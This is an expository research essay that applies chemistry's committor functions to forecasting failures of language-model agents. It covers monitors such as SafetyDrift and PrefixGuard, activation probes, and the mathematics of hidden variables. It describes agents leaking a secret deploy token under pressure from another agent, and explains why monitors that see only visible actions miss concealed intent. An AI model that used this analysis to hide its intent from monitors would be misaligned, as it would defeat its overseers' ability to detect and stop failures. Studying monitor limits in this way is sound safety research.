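# Concealed intent as a hidden variable in committor-based warnings of agent failure

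## Committors, agents and what an observer can see

A committor is the probability that a process, starting from its current state, reaches one set of states before another. Chemists use it to track molecules as they change from one stable shape to another. If the first set contains failures and the second contains safe outcomes, the committor can serve as an early warning, because it can rise before anything goes wrong. For agents built on language models, the usefulness of that warning depends on which facts about the agent are included in the state.

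Two such agents, both hypothetical, have to read a configuration file that contains a secret deploy token and write a short status report. The operator's rule is that the token must never leave its file. The two transcripts are identical for fourteen steps. At the fifteenth, one agent posts its report and stops, while the other posts the whole configuration file to the team channel. The job, the rule and the channel come from an experiment on two open-weight models in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026). Anyone who forecasts at step fourteen from the transcript alone must give both agents the same odds of leaking the token.

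### The committor and its equation

Let B be the failure set, every state in which the token has left its file, and let A be the safe set, every state in which the agent has finished and the token has not. Write T_B and T_A for the times at which the process first enters each set. Aristoff, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The fast committor machine*, give the committor of a state x in this compact form:

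q(x) = P(T_B < T_A, starting from x)

The committor equals 1 everywhere in B and 0 everywhere in A. It depends only on which of the two sets the system reaches first. This suits leaks, because nobody can take back a token once it has been posted. *SafetyDrift* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agents' visible actions and likewise treats violation as a state that the agent cannot leave.

Between the two sets, the committor obeys a simple averaging rule. If P(x, x′) is the probability that the process moves from x to x′ in one step, then for every x outside A and B

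q(x) = Σ P(x, x′) q(x′), summed over all next states x′.

The current risk is the average of the possible risks at the next step, each weighted by its probability. Helfmann, Ribera Borrell and colleagues (2020) prove this in a few lines in *Extending Transition Path Theory*. They split the event "B comes first" according to where the process goes next, which turns q(x), the probability of reaching B first from x, into a sum over the possible next states x′. Each term is the probability of moving to x′ times the probability of reaching B first, given that the process was at x and is now at x′. They then drop the condition that the process was at x, which reduces the second factor to q(x′).

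A chain with two intermediate states illustrates the rule. Suppose a monitor records only whether the agent's last action was a file operation ("Files") or a harmless post to the team channel ("Channel"), and the agent moves as follows, with invented numbers.

| From | to Files | to Channel | to A (finished safely) | to B (leaked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Channel | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

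The rule gives one equation per intermediate state:

q(Files) = 0.6 q(Files) + 0.2 q(Channel)

q(Channel) = 0.4 q(Files) + 0.2

The first equation gives q(Files) = 0.5 q(Channel). Substituting this into the second gives q(Channel) = 0.2 q(Channel) + 0.2, so q(Channel) = 0.25 and q(Files) = 0.125. Counting paths gives the same answer, and Helfmann and colleagues show that the two methods always agree. An agent in Channel leaks at once with probability 0.2. It returns to Files with probability 0.4, and from there it gets back to Channel before finishing half the time, so each round trip has probability 0.2. The total probability of leaking from Channel is therefore 0.2 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 0.25.

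An agent in Files cannot leak on its next step, but its committor is one in eight because a committor measures the chance of a leak at any point before the run ends, not just the immediate danger. A single harmless post to the channel then doubles the committor to one in four.

Real agents rarely run indefinitely, and Raghav stopped every episode after at most 20 rounds. For such finite runs, Helfmann and colleagues use a committor that depends on the step number n as well as the state. The averaging rule then relates the committor at step n to its values at step n + 1. At the last step the committor is 1 in B and 0 everywhere else, so a run that times out before reaching B does not count as a failure.

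### Estimating it by restarts

Solving the equation requires the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, one can estimate the committor more directly by restarting the process from state x many times, letting each run continue until it reaches A or B, and counting the share that end in B. With a molecule, the experimenter restores the positions of the atoms and draws new random momenta for each run. Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, give 50 to 100 runs per state as typical, a number kept low by the computation that simulation requires. With an agent, one would restore the conversation, the files and the model exactly as they were at an intermediate step and sample many continuations, which are called branching rollouts.

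Each run ends in one of two ways, so the count behaves like a series of coin tosses. Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, give the standard error for M runs:

standard error = √( q(1 − q) / M )

For the Channel state above, with q = 0.25 and M = 100, the standard error is 0.043, so a hundred runs would typically produce between about 16 and 34 leaks. The error is largest at q = 0.5, where chemists most want precision. For safety, the problem is small committors, where the error is large relative to the committor. If the true committor is 0.01, a hundred runs have a standard error of about 0.01, and more than a third of such trials would contain no failures. Reducing the error to a tenth of the committor would take about 9,900 runs, each carried through to the end. Restarts are therefore a good way to check a forecast at a few states, but are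 poorly suited to monitoring every step of a working agent.

### The Markov property

The step in the proof that drops "was at x" assumes the Markov property, which means that the process's future depends on its past only through its present state. Without this property, the odds at x′ would depend on how the process got there, so q(x′) would not be a single number and the averaging rule would have no definite value to average.

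Whether the Markov property holds depends on how the system is described as well as on the system itself. Suppose that, in the two-state chain, an agent that has already posted once is more likely to leak in its next post. The "channel" state would then combine agents with different chances of leaking, and the equations above would solve the wrong problem. Splitting the state into "first post" and "later post" would fix this. Weare and Dinner make the same point about molecules. A simulation that tracks every position and velocity is Markovian by construction, but a description that keeps only some of the variables generally is not.

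### Where the idea comes from

Ma and Li trace the committor to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on how ions recombine, and date its adoption as the general standard for such problems to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Li, Lin and Ren (2019), in *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning*, describe molecules that stay in one stable arrangement for a long time and then jump to another. The time already spent in an arrangement is therefore a bad guide to how near the jump is, and the committor is a much better one. Two configurations with the same committor have the same odds of completing the transition, however different they look, and a value of one half means both outcomes are equally likely.

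Chemists call a quantity that tracks the progress of a transition a reaction coordinate. Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino (2026), in *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions*, state that the committor is the optimal reaction coordinate. Weare and Dinner call it "arguably" optimal, and the review *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* says that many consider it ideal. Committors are also used well beyond chemistry. Petersen and colleagues mention forecasts of El Niño and the chance that a gene variant takes over a population instead of dying out.

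### What a language-model agent is

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called its context, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. The same context can therefore lead to different continuations, which is one reason an agent's committor can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even for an observer who knows everything about the agent.

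An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. In Raghav's experiment, the context opens with a system prompt that sets out the agent's role, the operator's rule and the available tools. The agent can use these tools to list, read and write files, run tests, and post to the team channel. The rest of the context contains the task, messages from a second agent that keeps asking for the secret, the first agent's earlier replies and tool calls, and the result of each call. At every step the model reads the whole context and produces either a message or a tool call, and a program carries out any tool call.

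Some models write out reasoning before they answer. Of Raghav's two models, gpt-oss-20b does this in private, and Qwen3-32B ran with the feature off. A model's choice of action is not always fixed when its reasoning begins. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks, over the course of a model's reasoning, the probability of the action it eventually takes out of four options. That probability averaged 0.34 before any reasoning, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess. The chance that the preferred action would change by the next measuring point fell from 0.133 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.019 in the last. After the probability of the eventual action had passed 0.9, the preferred action still changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

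As the network processes its input text, it computes internal numbers called activations. Every layer produces a long list of them for every token. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change during a run, so the agent's next output depends on its past only through what is now in the context. The context, the weights, the files and the other participants therefore together make up a Markov state. This state is so large that it practically never repeats, and no one can fill in a table of its transition probabilities, so any workable forecast has to use a summary of it.

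### Probes, AUROC and lead time

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from a model's activations. The score from Raghav's probe is a weighted sum of the activations at a chosen layer, with learned weights, plus a constant. The labels mark which of the agent's calls went on to leak the secret. One version uses the activations at the last token of the input, so its score is ready before the model writes anything. Another scores every token of the private reasoning and keeps the highest score. A score above a threshold raises an alarm, and Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of the calls in harmless control episodes would exceed it.

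The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two leaking calls score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The leaking call scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that is the same for every case gets 0.5, no better than guessing. Raghav compares calls only within the same scenario and round, because leaks cluster in the early rounds and a rule that simply gave early calls higher scores would otherwise get an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. A probe can therefore rank calls very well without its scores being probabilities, let alone committors.

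AUROC also doesn't measure how early a warning comes. Lead time is the number of steps between a warning and the act it warns of. In one of Raghav's episodes, the agent reads the token in the first round, refuses to share it in each of the next four, and posts it in the sixth, after its colleague has recast the request as a routine handoff. Raghav asks three questions about each call from the second round on: whether the episode will ever leak, whether it will leak in this round or the next, and whether this call is the one that leaks. A detector that predicts only the last gives a lead time of zero steps. It can still stop the message from going out, because its score is available before the message exists, but it leaves no time to investigate.

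### Observable state and concealed intent

The observable state is what the monitor records about the agent at a given step, such as tool calls, messages and files touched, so it varies with the monitor. In the episodes Raghav used for development, 44% of Qwen3-32B's leaks were sent as the plain reply at the end of a turn, and a monitor that logged only tool calls would have missed them.

Concealed intent is a goal or plan that affects the agent's later behaviour but does not show in its current observable state. "Intent" here means any persistent variable that changes later behaviour, and does not imply that the agent has a mind, wishes or awareness. It could be a line in a system prompt that the monitor never receives, a note in unlogged reasoning that stays in the context, or a disposition that training has left in the weights. Even a simple rule such as "after the fifteenth step, post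 the file" would qualify.

The two transcripts at the start could also have differed by chance alone. If both agents were copies of one model with the same context, and random sampling at step fifteen gave different results, their committors at step fourteen were equal. Raghav's episodes are closer to this case, because the pressure to leak was visible and the model had no instruction to leak. Qwen3-32B leaked in 66 of the 152 development episodes in which the second agent asked for the secret. If one of the two agents at the start instead had a hidden instruction to post the file, its committor at step fourteen was already near 1 and the other's was near 0.

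Restarting the agents could distinguish these two explanations, provided that each restart copies the whole agent, including its weights and context. If chance made the difference, a hundred runs of each agent from step fourteen would produce about the same share of leaks. If an instruction did, nearly all of one agent's runs would leak and almost none of the other's. Counting the outcomes of other agents with the same transcript cannot distinguish the explanations, because it gives the same figure for both agents.

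## Forecasting agent failure from observable states

Restarting an agent at every step takes too much computation for live use, so working monitors learn from finished runs. They describe each step by a few visible facts and count how often runs with those facts later went wrong. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no facts, such as whether a household agent has left the kitchen while the stove is on. Its monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving scenarios, it warned of collisions and traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. *SafetyDrift* applies the same approach to agents that handle files, code and email, and comes closest to a committor built on a language-model agent's visible behaviour.

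### Five risk levels from tool calls

The state in *SafetyDrift* has three parts. Data exposure is the most sensitive kind of data the agent has accessed so far: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials. Tool escalation is the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from read-only access through file writing and code execution to the network. Reversibility describes whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all. Data exposure and tool escalation never fall during a run, so an agent that has read a password stays at "credentials" until the end. *SafetyDrift* justifies its Markov assumption by arguing that the current state therefore records some of the run's history.

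Twelve rules, applied in order, sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL and VIOLATED. Reading credentials puts an agent at ELEVATED, and running code as well moves it to CRITICAL. Access to sensitive data or credentials, combined with an irreversible network action, puts it at VIOLATED.

The data come from Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, working in a simulated environment. It attempted 40 tasks between five and ten times each, for a total of 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. Ten tasks involved data handling, ten system administration, ten research and communication, and ten code debugging. The researchers set aside 72 runs for testing and counted 2,375 transitions in the other 285, which gave these probabilities for a single step:

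| From | to SAFE | to MILD | to ELEVATED | to CRITICAL | to VIOLATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| MILD | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| VIOLATED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Why every agent fails in the end

A standard formula turns such a table into the probability of eventual failure. Let Q be the part of the table that covers moves among the states a run can still leave, and let R list the chance of failing on the next step from each of them. The fundamental matrix is

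N = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The entry of N for states i and j is the expected number of steps a run spends in j if it starts in i. Multiplying those steps by the chance of failure at each one, and adding up over all j, gives the probability of ending in failure, which is the product NR. In the two-state chain of the previous section, an agent in Files makes 0.625 visits to Channel on average and leaks on 0.2 of them, which gives the committor of 0.125 found there by other means.

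In *SafetyDrift* every entry of NR equals 1. For a run starting at MILD, the rounded table implies an average of 3.8 steps at MILD, 2.6 at ELEVATED and 4.5 at CRITICAL. Multiplying these by the violation probabilities of 0.13, 0.07 and 0.07 gives 0.50, 0.18 and 0.32, which sum to 1. The paper attributes this certainty of violation to exposure and escalation never falling. A more basic cause is that the chain has no state for finishing safely. When an agent completes a debugging task, the record stops without a transition to mark the ending. Violation is therefore the only exit, and a chain that runs forever must eventually reach it. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation.

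The chain therefore lacks the safe set that a committor needs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) supplies one by fitting a chain with two end states, task success and fatal failure. It then computes the probability that a run reaches success first. If every run ends in one of the two states, the committor is one minus that probability. The method has passed its checks only on simulated traces, and tests on raw agent runs are still to come.

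*SafetyDrift* keeps its single exit and limits the horizon instead. If P is the whole table, the chance of a violation within h steps is the entry for the agent's current level in the VIOLATED column of Pʰ. An agent at CRITICAL avoids a violation on each step with probability 0.93. It avoids one for five steps in a row with probability 0.93⁵, or about 0.70, so its five-step risk is about 30% (29.5% unrounded). The finite horizon matters because the expected time to a violation, calculated from the rounded table, is 11 steps from MILD and about 14 from the other levels, which is longer than the average run. The forecast still assumes that the agent keeps working for all five steps, so it tends to overstate the risk from an agent that is about to finish.

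### MILD above CRITICAL

In the five-step forecasts, an agent at MILD has a 46.3% chance of a violation, compared with 29.5% for an agent at CRITICAL, although CRITICAL is supposed to be the more dangerous level.

Task category explains why the pooled risk does not rise consistently with level. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 in system administration and 2 of 67 in debugging. MILD steps come disproportionately from communication tasks, while CRITICAL steps are spread over all four categories. When the researchers fitted a separate table to each category, the five-step risk at MILD was 85.1% in communication tasks and below 5% in the two technical categories, so the pooled figure of 46.3% is inaccurate for both groups. According to the paper, higher levels carry higher risk within each category.

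Pooling task types can reverse the order of risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the risk is 85% at MILD and 95% at CRITICAL in communication tasks, and 3% and 5% in technical tasks, so CRITICAL is worse in both. If half of all MILD steps but only a quarter of CRITICAL steps come from communication tasks, the pooled risk is 44% at MILD and about 28% at CRITICAL.

The category was plain from the task description rather than concealed, and the distortion disappeared once the researchers used it. The pooled forecast was wrong only because it averaged over a variable that affects the future. Leaving any such variable out of the state generally has this effect.

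An omitted category may also account for part of the chain's memory. A chi-squared test rejects the first-order Markov property at p < 0.001, and accuracy in predicting the next state rises from 75.3% with the current state alone to 81.6% with the last two states and 83.6% with the last three. If each category has its own transition table, an agent's recent path carries information about its category, so the pooled data would show memory even if no single category had any. The paper doesn't test this explanation. It keeps the first-order model because a lookup takes little compute and because a monitor that also used the previous state had identical detection and false-alarm rates.

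*Measuring the Unmeasurable* sets a stricter standard and accepts a chain only if a second-order model does not fit better after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also compares predicted and observed times to success, but this check is weak on its own. In simulations with 15 sets of traces from a second-order process, every first-order chain passed the timing check but failed the comparison with a second-order model. A chain can get the timing of outcomes right and still be wrong about what an agent in a given state will do next.

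### How much of the forecast is the task

The finished monitor has a table and an alarm threshold for each category. On the 72 test runs, it detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps ahead. A language model that judged each action separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised both figures. The test set is small, so the 95% interval for the monitor's false-alarm rate is wide, from 5% to 27%.

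The published counts can be used to compare the monitor with a simpler rule that raises an alarm on every data-handling and communication task and on no others. The test set holds about a fifth of each category, so it should contain about 16 violating and 4 safe data-handling runs and 20 violating communication runs. The rule would detect about 36 of the 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms, the same as the monitor, without using any information about the agent's actions. The headline rates are therefore no evidence that the monitor can tell a dangerous run from a safe run of the same task. The monitor may still use more than the category, and the timing of its warnings does depend on what the agent does. A small comparison in the paper also suggests that the risk depends on the task. In 19 runs with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, the chance of moving from MILD to VIOLATED was 11.6% per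 step, against 11.9% for Sonnet.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show how common this problem is among forecasts of ordinary task failure. In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task. Across 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall. A predictor that used the agent's first five turns reached 0.69 overall, but only 0.54 among runs of the same task by the same model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that, on one of their datasets, stopping runs early is worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

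*SafetyDrift* derives its violation label from the same tool-level state as its forecast. The labels are based on whether an agent called the email tool after reading sensitive data, not on what the email contained. A task that requires customer records and ends with an email can therefore count as a violation even if the agent carefully removed the personal details. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. If a post to the team channel counts as an irreversible network action, both agents in this report's opening example would end at VIOLATED, including the one that kept the token secret. The 94.7% measures how well the chain predicts when the labelling rule will apply, and the share of those cases that were real leaks is unknown.

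### Using the whole run so far

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-made risk levels with a learned summary of the agent's visible history. It records each step's action, tool, arguments and result, and assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that carries a running summary from step to step, then updates a risk score. The same event can raise the score after one history and leave it low after another, so the forecast doesn't depend on the current step being a Markov state.

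Labeling the training data requires only the final verdict on each run. For a horizon of H steps, a step counts as positive if the run failed and ended within H further steps. With no limit on H, every step of a failed run is positive, and the score estimates the history committor, the probability of failure given everything observed so far. Failure here means the agent did not complete its task, whether or not it did anything unsafe.

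Huang and colleagues used 62,227 runs from four benchmarks, covering web browsing, customer service, packaged skills and command-line work. They set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger it. In the table, recall is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm before their last step. Lead is the fraction of the run remaining when the alarm goes off, averaged over all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero.

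| Benchmark | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | False alarms, H = 3 | Recall, no limit | Lead, no limit | False alarms, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 0.04 | 7% | 66% | 0.40 | 9% |
| τ²-Bench | 100% | 0.17 | 12% | 88% | 0.55 | 11% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 0.06 | 9% | 70% | 0.56 | 10% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 0.22 | 10% | 88% | 0.62 | 11% |

Averaged over all the horizons tested, recall ranges from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench, and lead from 0.15 to 0.39. The four comparison methods had leads of 0.03 to 0.12. Longer horizons give earlier warnings, but on three of the four benchmarks the version with no horizon limit missed more failures than the three-step version. Short horizons can leave almost no time to act. WebArena runs average 9.3 steps, so a lead of 0.04 is about a third of a step.

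Part of this performance may again come from recognising the task. Every task in the test set also occurs in the training set, and Huang and colleagues have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. On τ²-Bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run using only the failure rate of the same agent's other attempts at the same task, and obtained a median AUROC of 0.855. In Huang and colleagues' model, the order of events contributes less than the design suggests. A simpler network that averaged the step records, ignoring their order, ranked risky steps better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two, with an average difference of less than 2.5 percentage points on each.

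Some of the signal does come from the individual run. Huang and colleagues describe two attempts to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. Both begin with the same diagnosis. One agent then checks the network mode and fixes the fault. The other calls a tool that doesn't exist, repeats failed repairs and never changes the network mode. The alarm sounds at step 13 of 20, after the runs have visibly diverged.

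### Failures that build up in view

Other monitors also rely on visible signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) combine counts of repeated actions, loops and errors with a measure of how consistently the agent answers repeated questions about its next move. On live websites, this method achieved AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.85 across five models. They label a run as failing from the first serious error that the agent never corrects, because the earlier steps could equally belong to a successful run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that measures of a model's uncertainty are of little use for forecasting failure early in long runs, and that failed and successful runs separate clearly only near the end.

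In all these settings, forecasts improve once the failure has begun to show in the record. A data leak, as *SafetyDrift* defines it, requires the agent to access the data and then use the network, and both actions change its recorded state. The stuck repair agent repeats itself. Neither agent had a reason to hide its actions, since both were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Pan and colleagues ask the agent several times at each step what it intends to do and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of risk, so an agent that gave the same false answer every time would appear perfectly consistent.

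## What is lost when a variable is left out of the state

A monitor keeps a few facts about an agent and drops the rest. Describing a system by only some of its variables is called projection. The full state is a pair (y, z), where y is everything the monitor records and z is everything else that affects what happens next. For the agent with the deploy token, y is the transcript and z could be a hidden instruction to post the file. The task category that *SafetyDrift* first pooled and then restored was also part of z, although nobody had concealed it.

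### The observable committor

The full committor q(y, z) is the probability of failure given both parts of the state. A monitor that sees only y has to average over the hidden values compatible with it:

q̄(y) = E[ q(y, z) | y ] = Σ P(z | y) q(y, z), summed over all hidden values z

This average, q̄(y), is the observable committor. The formula is the law of total probability, because a run now at y has the hidden value z with probability P(z | y) and then fails with probability q(y, z). Estimating q̄(y) doesn't require knowing z. *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights* (Strand, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to use restarts that share a value of y instead of a full state.

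The weights P(z | y) are a property of the collection of runs, not of any one agent. Suppose a hidden instruction makes a leak certain, and no agent leaks without it. If half of the sampled runs contain the instruction, the observable committor at step fourteen is 0.5. If one run in a hundred contains it, the observable committor is 0.01. Each agent's full committor is the same in both collections, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of fifty. A monitor trained on test runs in which hidden instructions are common will therefore overstate the risk where they are rare, and one trained where they are rare will understate it where they are common.

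Chemists have a similar worry because they often push simulations towards rare configurations to collect enough of them. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) includes a check for one pair of ions. It used simulations without any push, took 581 configurations with the ions a critical distance apart, and estimated each configuration's committor from 500 restarts. The distribution of committors had the same shape as in the pushed simulations. The equivalent check for an agent would need runs from the setting where the agent will work.

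The chemists' restart method itself leaves out the momenta of the atoms. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) explains when this matters. In slow, diffusive changes, momenta fade quickly compared with the time needed to cross the barrier, so positions are enough. In fast reactions over steep, narrow barriers, the initial momentum can affect the outcome, and a committor averaged over momenta may lose that information. How much is lost by omitting a variable depends on how long it lasts compared with the event.

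### Visible, hidden and open uncertainty

Let F equal 1 if a run ends in failure and 0 if it ends safely. Take a collection of runs, each at some intermediate state, with an overall failure rate of p. The variance of F is then p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits any variance into the variance of the conditional averages and the average of the conditional variances. Conditioning on y gives

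Var(F) = Var(q̄) + E[ Var(F | y) ]

Among runs with the same y, the law applies again, this time conditioning on z. The average of F given both parts is q(y, z), and a yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so

Var(F | y) = Var(q | y) + E[ q(1 − q) | y ]

Substituting this into the first equation gives

Var(F) = Var(q̄) + E[ Var(q | y) ] + E[ q(1 − q) ]

The visible part, Var(q̄), measures how much the forecast differs between visible states. The hidden part, E[Var(q | y)], measures how much the full committors differ among runs that look the same to the monitor. These differences come from parts of the present state that the monitor can't see. The open part, E[q(1 − q)], is the uncertainty that would remain for an observer who knew the full state, from sources such as the random draws of future tokens.

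In an example set of runs, half of the agents have not yet opened the secret file, each with a full committor of 0.1. The other half have opened it. Of these, half have a hidden instruction and a full committor of 0.9, and the rest have a full committor of 0.3. The observable committor is 0.1 before the file is opened and 0.6 afterwards, and the overall failure rate is 0.35. The table compares this mixed set with two simpler sets in which all transcripts are identical.

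| Set of runs | Visible | Hidden | Open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half have an instruction that makes a leak certain; the rest never leak | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No instructions; each run leaks with probability 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixed set | 0.0625 | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.2275 |

The top two rows have the same forecast and total variance, but learning z would remove all of the uncertainty in one and none in the other.

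The split also gives a limit on forecast accuracy. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the observable committor has the lowest average penalty of any forecast based on y alone, and that penalty is the sum of the hidden and open parts. A forecaster who also knew z could reduce it to the open part. Additional measurements of the present state can therefore lower the average penalty by at most the hidden part. In the mixed set, perfect knowledge of z would lower it from 0.165 to 0.12.

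An ordinary log of finished runs can't separate the hidden part from the open part, because each run passes through its state once and has one outcome, and one outcome per state isn't enough to estimate the square of that state's failure probability. Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner (2025) face the same obstacle, known as the double sampling problem, when they measure the error of a fitted committor in *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate*.

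Two independent continuations from one exactly restored state end differently with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the open part. Pairs of separate runs that match only in y disagree with probability 2q̄(1 − q̄), so half the share that disagree estimates the sum of the hidden and open parts. In the mixed set, 24% of the restored pairs and 33% of the visibly matched pairs would disagree, so the hidden part is half the difference, or 0.045.

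### Why quiet steps change the odds

Leaving out z generally destroys the Markov property as well. Suppose half of all runs have a 0.5 probability of failing at each step, and the other half never fail. The monitor records only whether a run is still quiet or has failed.

Each kind on its own is a Markov chain with a constant chance of failure, but the mixture is not. At the start, the visible chance of failure on the next step is 0.25. After one quiet step, half of the risky runs have failed, leaving one for every two safe runs, and the chance falls to 0.167. After two quiet steps, there is one risky run for every four safe ones, and the chance is 0.10. After n quiet steps, it is 0.5 / (1 + 2ⁿ). The chance falls because a growing share of the surviving agents were safe from the start, not because any agent became safer.

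A first-order chain has one state for all quiet steps, so it gives each of them the same chance of failure. Suppose runs stop after ten steps. A risky run lasts about two steps and fails once, while a safe run adds ten quiet steps. Counting transitions therefore gives about one failure in twelve steps, or 0.083. This estimate is a third of the true chance at the start and too high from the third quiet step on. The chain predicts that 58% of runs will fail within ten steps, when about 50% do. For a run that has been quiet for five steps, it predicts a 35% chance of failure in the remaining five, when the true chance is 3%.

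The proof of the averaging rule for committors shows where the error enters. For visible states, the correct version is

q̄(y) = Σ P(y′ | y) E[ q(y′, z′) | now at y′, previously at y ], summed over all next visible states y′

The averaging rule replaces the last factor with q̄(y′). This is valid only if runs arriving from y have the same average full committor as all the other runs at y′. When the route to y′ carries information about z, these averages usually differ, in which case the share of runs at y that fail differs from the solution of the averaging rule on the visible transition table.

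In *Reactive Flux Matching*, Aggarwal, Boffi and colleagues (2026) point out that the full committor is generally not a function of the reduced variables alone, and that methods which learn a committor from those variables make "uncontrolled approximations". They instead learn the average velocity of the trajectories that travel from A to B, which stays well defined after projection onto the reduced variables. This velocity describes the usual routes to B, but it can't give the probability that a run still in progress will fail, because it is learned only from trajectories that reached B.

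The history committor corrects the forecast differently, by replacing P(z | y) with the probability of z given the entire record. If the runs above could continue indefinitely, every risky run would eventually fail, and the history committor would be 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ) after n quiet steps. It would start at 0.5 and fall to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11 over the first three.

### When states can be merged without loss

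Some variables are safe to drop. Sort the full states into blocks, one for each visible state y. The chain is lumpable if, for any two blocks, every full state in one has the same total probability of moving into the other in one step:

Σ P((y, z), (y′, z′)), summed over all z′, is the same for every z

The visible process is then Markovian, whatever the mix of hidden values. Merging the states into blocks also leaves the committor unchanged. Solving the averaging rule on the blocks gives each block a value, which we can assign to every full state in it. Since every full state in a block moves to the other blocks with the same probabilities, these values also satisfy the averaging rule for the full chain. If every run eventually reaches A or B, that rule has only one solution, so the block values are the full committors. They do not depend on z, so the hidden part of the variance is zero.

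The two kinds of run above violate the condition because one leaves the quiet state with probability 0.5 and the other never leaves it. *SafetyDrift*'s MILD level also violates it, given how much the risk at that level varied with the task.

Merging states can leave the committor unchanged even when the chain is not lumpable. Suppose that at one visible state, hurried agents move to A with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.4 at every step, while slow agents move to each with probability 0.1. The chain is not lumpable because the two kinds leave at different speeds, but both have a committor of 0.5. A monitor can therefore ignore an agent's speed when forecasting which set the agent reaches first, but not when forecasting failure within five steps, because that risk is 50% for a hurried agent and 34% for a slow one.

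### The missing solvent

Chemists ran into hidden variables while studying dissolved salt. In water, a sodium ion and a chloride ion can stay next to each other for some time before they separate. The distance between them is the obvious variable, and the free energy has a barrier along it between the paired and separated states. If distance alone determined the committor, every configuration at the top of that barrier would have a value close to 0.5.

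In 1999, Geissler, Dellago and Chandler found that the distance between a sodium ion and a chloride ion in water is not enough to predict whether the pair will rejoin or separate. *Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation* (Okada, Okada and colleagues, 2025) recounts the experiment, which held the ions at the barrier distance and computed committors for the resulting configurations. Most values were near 0 or 1 and relatively few were near 0.5, so most pairs were already almost certain to rejoin or to separate, even though all had nearly the same distance. The difference was in the water around the sodium ion, which mostly had five close neighbours when the pair was going to rejoin and six when it was going to separate. The surroundings of the chloride ion hardly differed. With distance fixed, none of the uncertainty about the outcome is visible, meaning explained by distance. Because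 the committors are so close to 0 and 1, the hidden part, which the full configuration would resolve, is much larger than the open part, which even the full configuration would leave unresolved.

Leaving out the water also gives the wrong timescale. Geissler and colleagues report that ions in contact stay together for about 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on average, while a standard theory that uses only the distance between them predicts about 3. The researchers attribute the difference to energy barriers in the omitted water rather than to random buffeting of the ions.

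Okada and colleagues repeated the committor calculation on 7,600 configurations with 100 restarts each, and again found values tending towards 0 and 1. Their sample covers the whole range of distances between the two stable states, so distance causes some of the spread. The original experiment is therefore cleaner evidence that distance is not enough. They then trained a neural network to predict the committor from 1,296 descriptions of how atoms are arranged around the ions. Its typical error on configurations outside the training set was 0.128. Restart noise accounts for an error of at most 0.05 with 100 runs, so some of the error came from the network or its inputs. However, among configurations with a predicted committor near 0.5, the measured values began to gather around 0.5.

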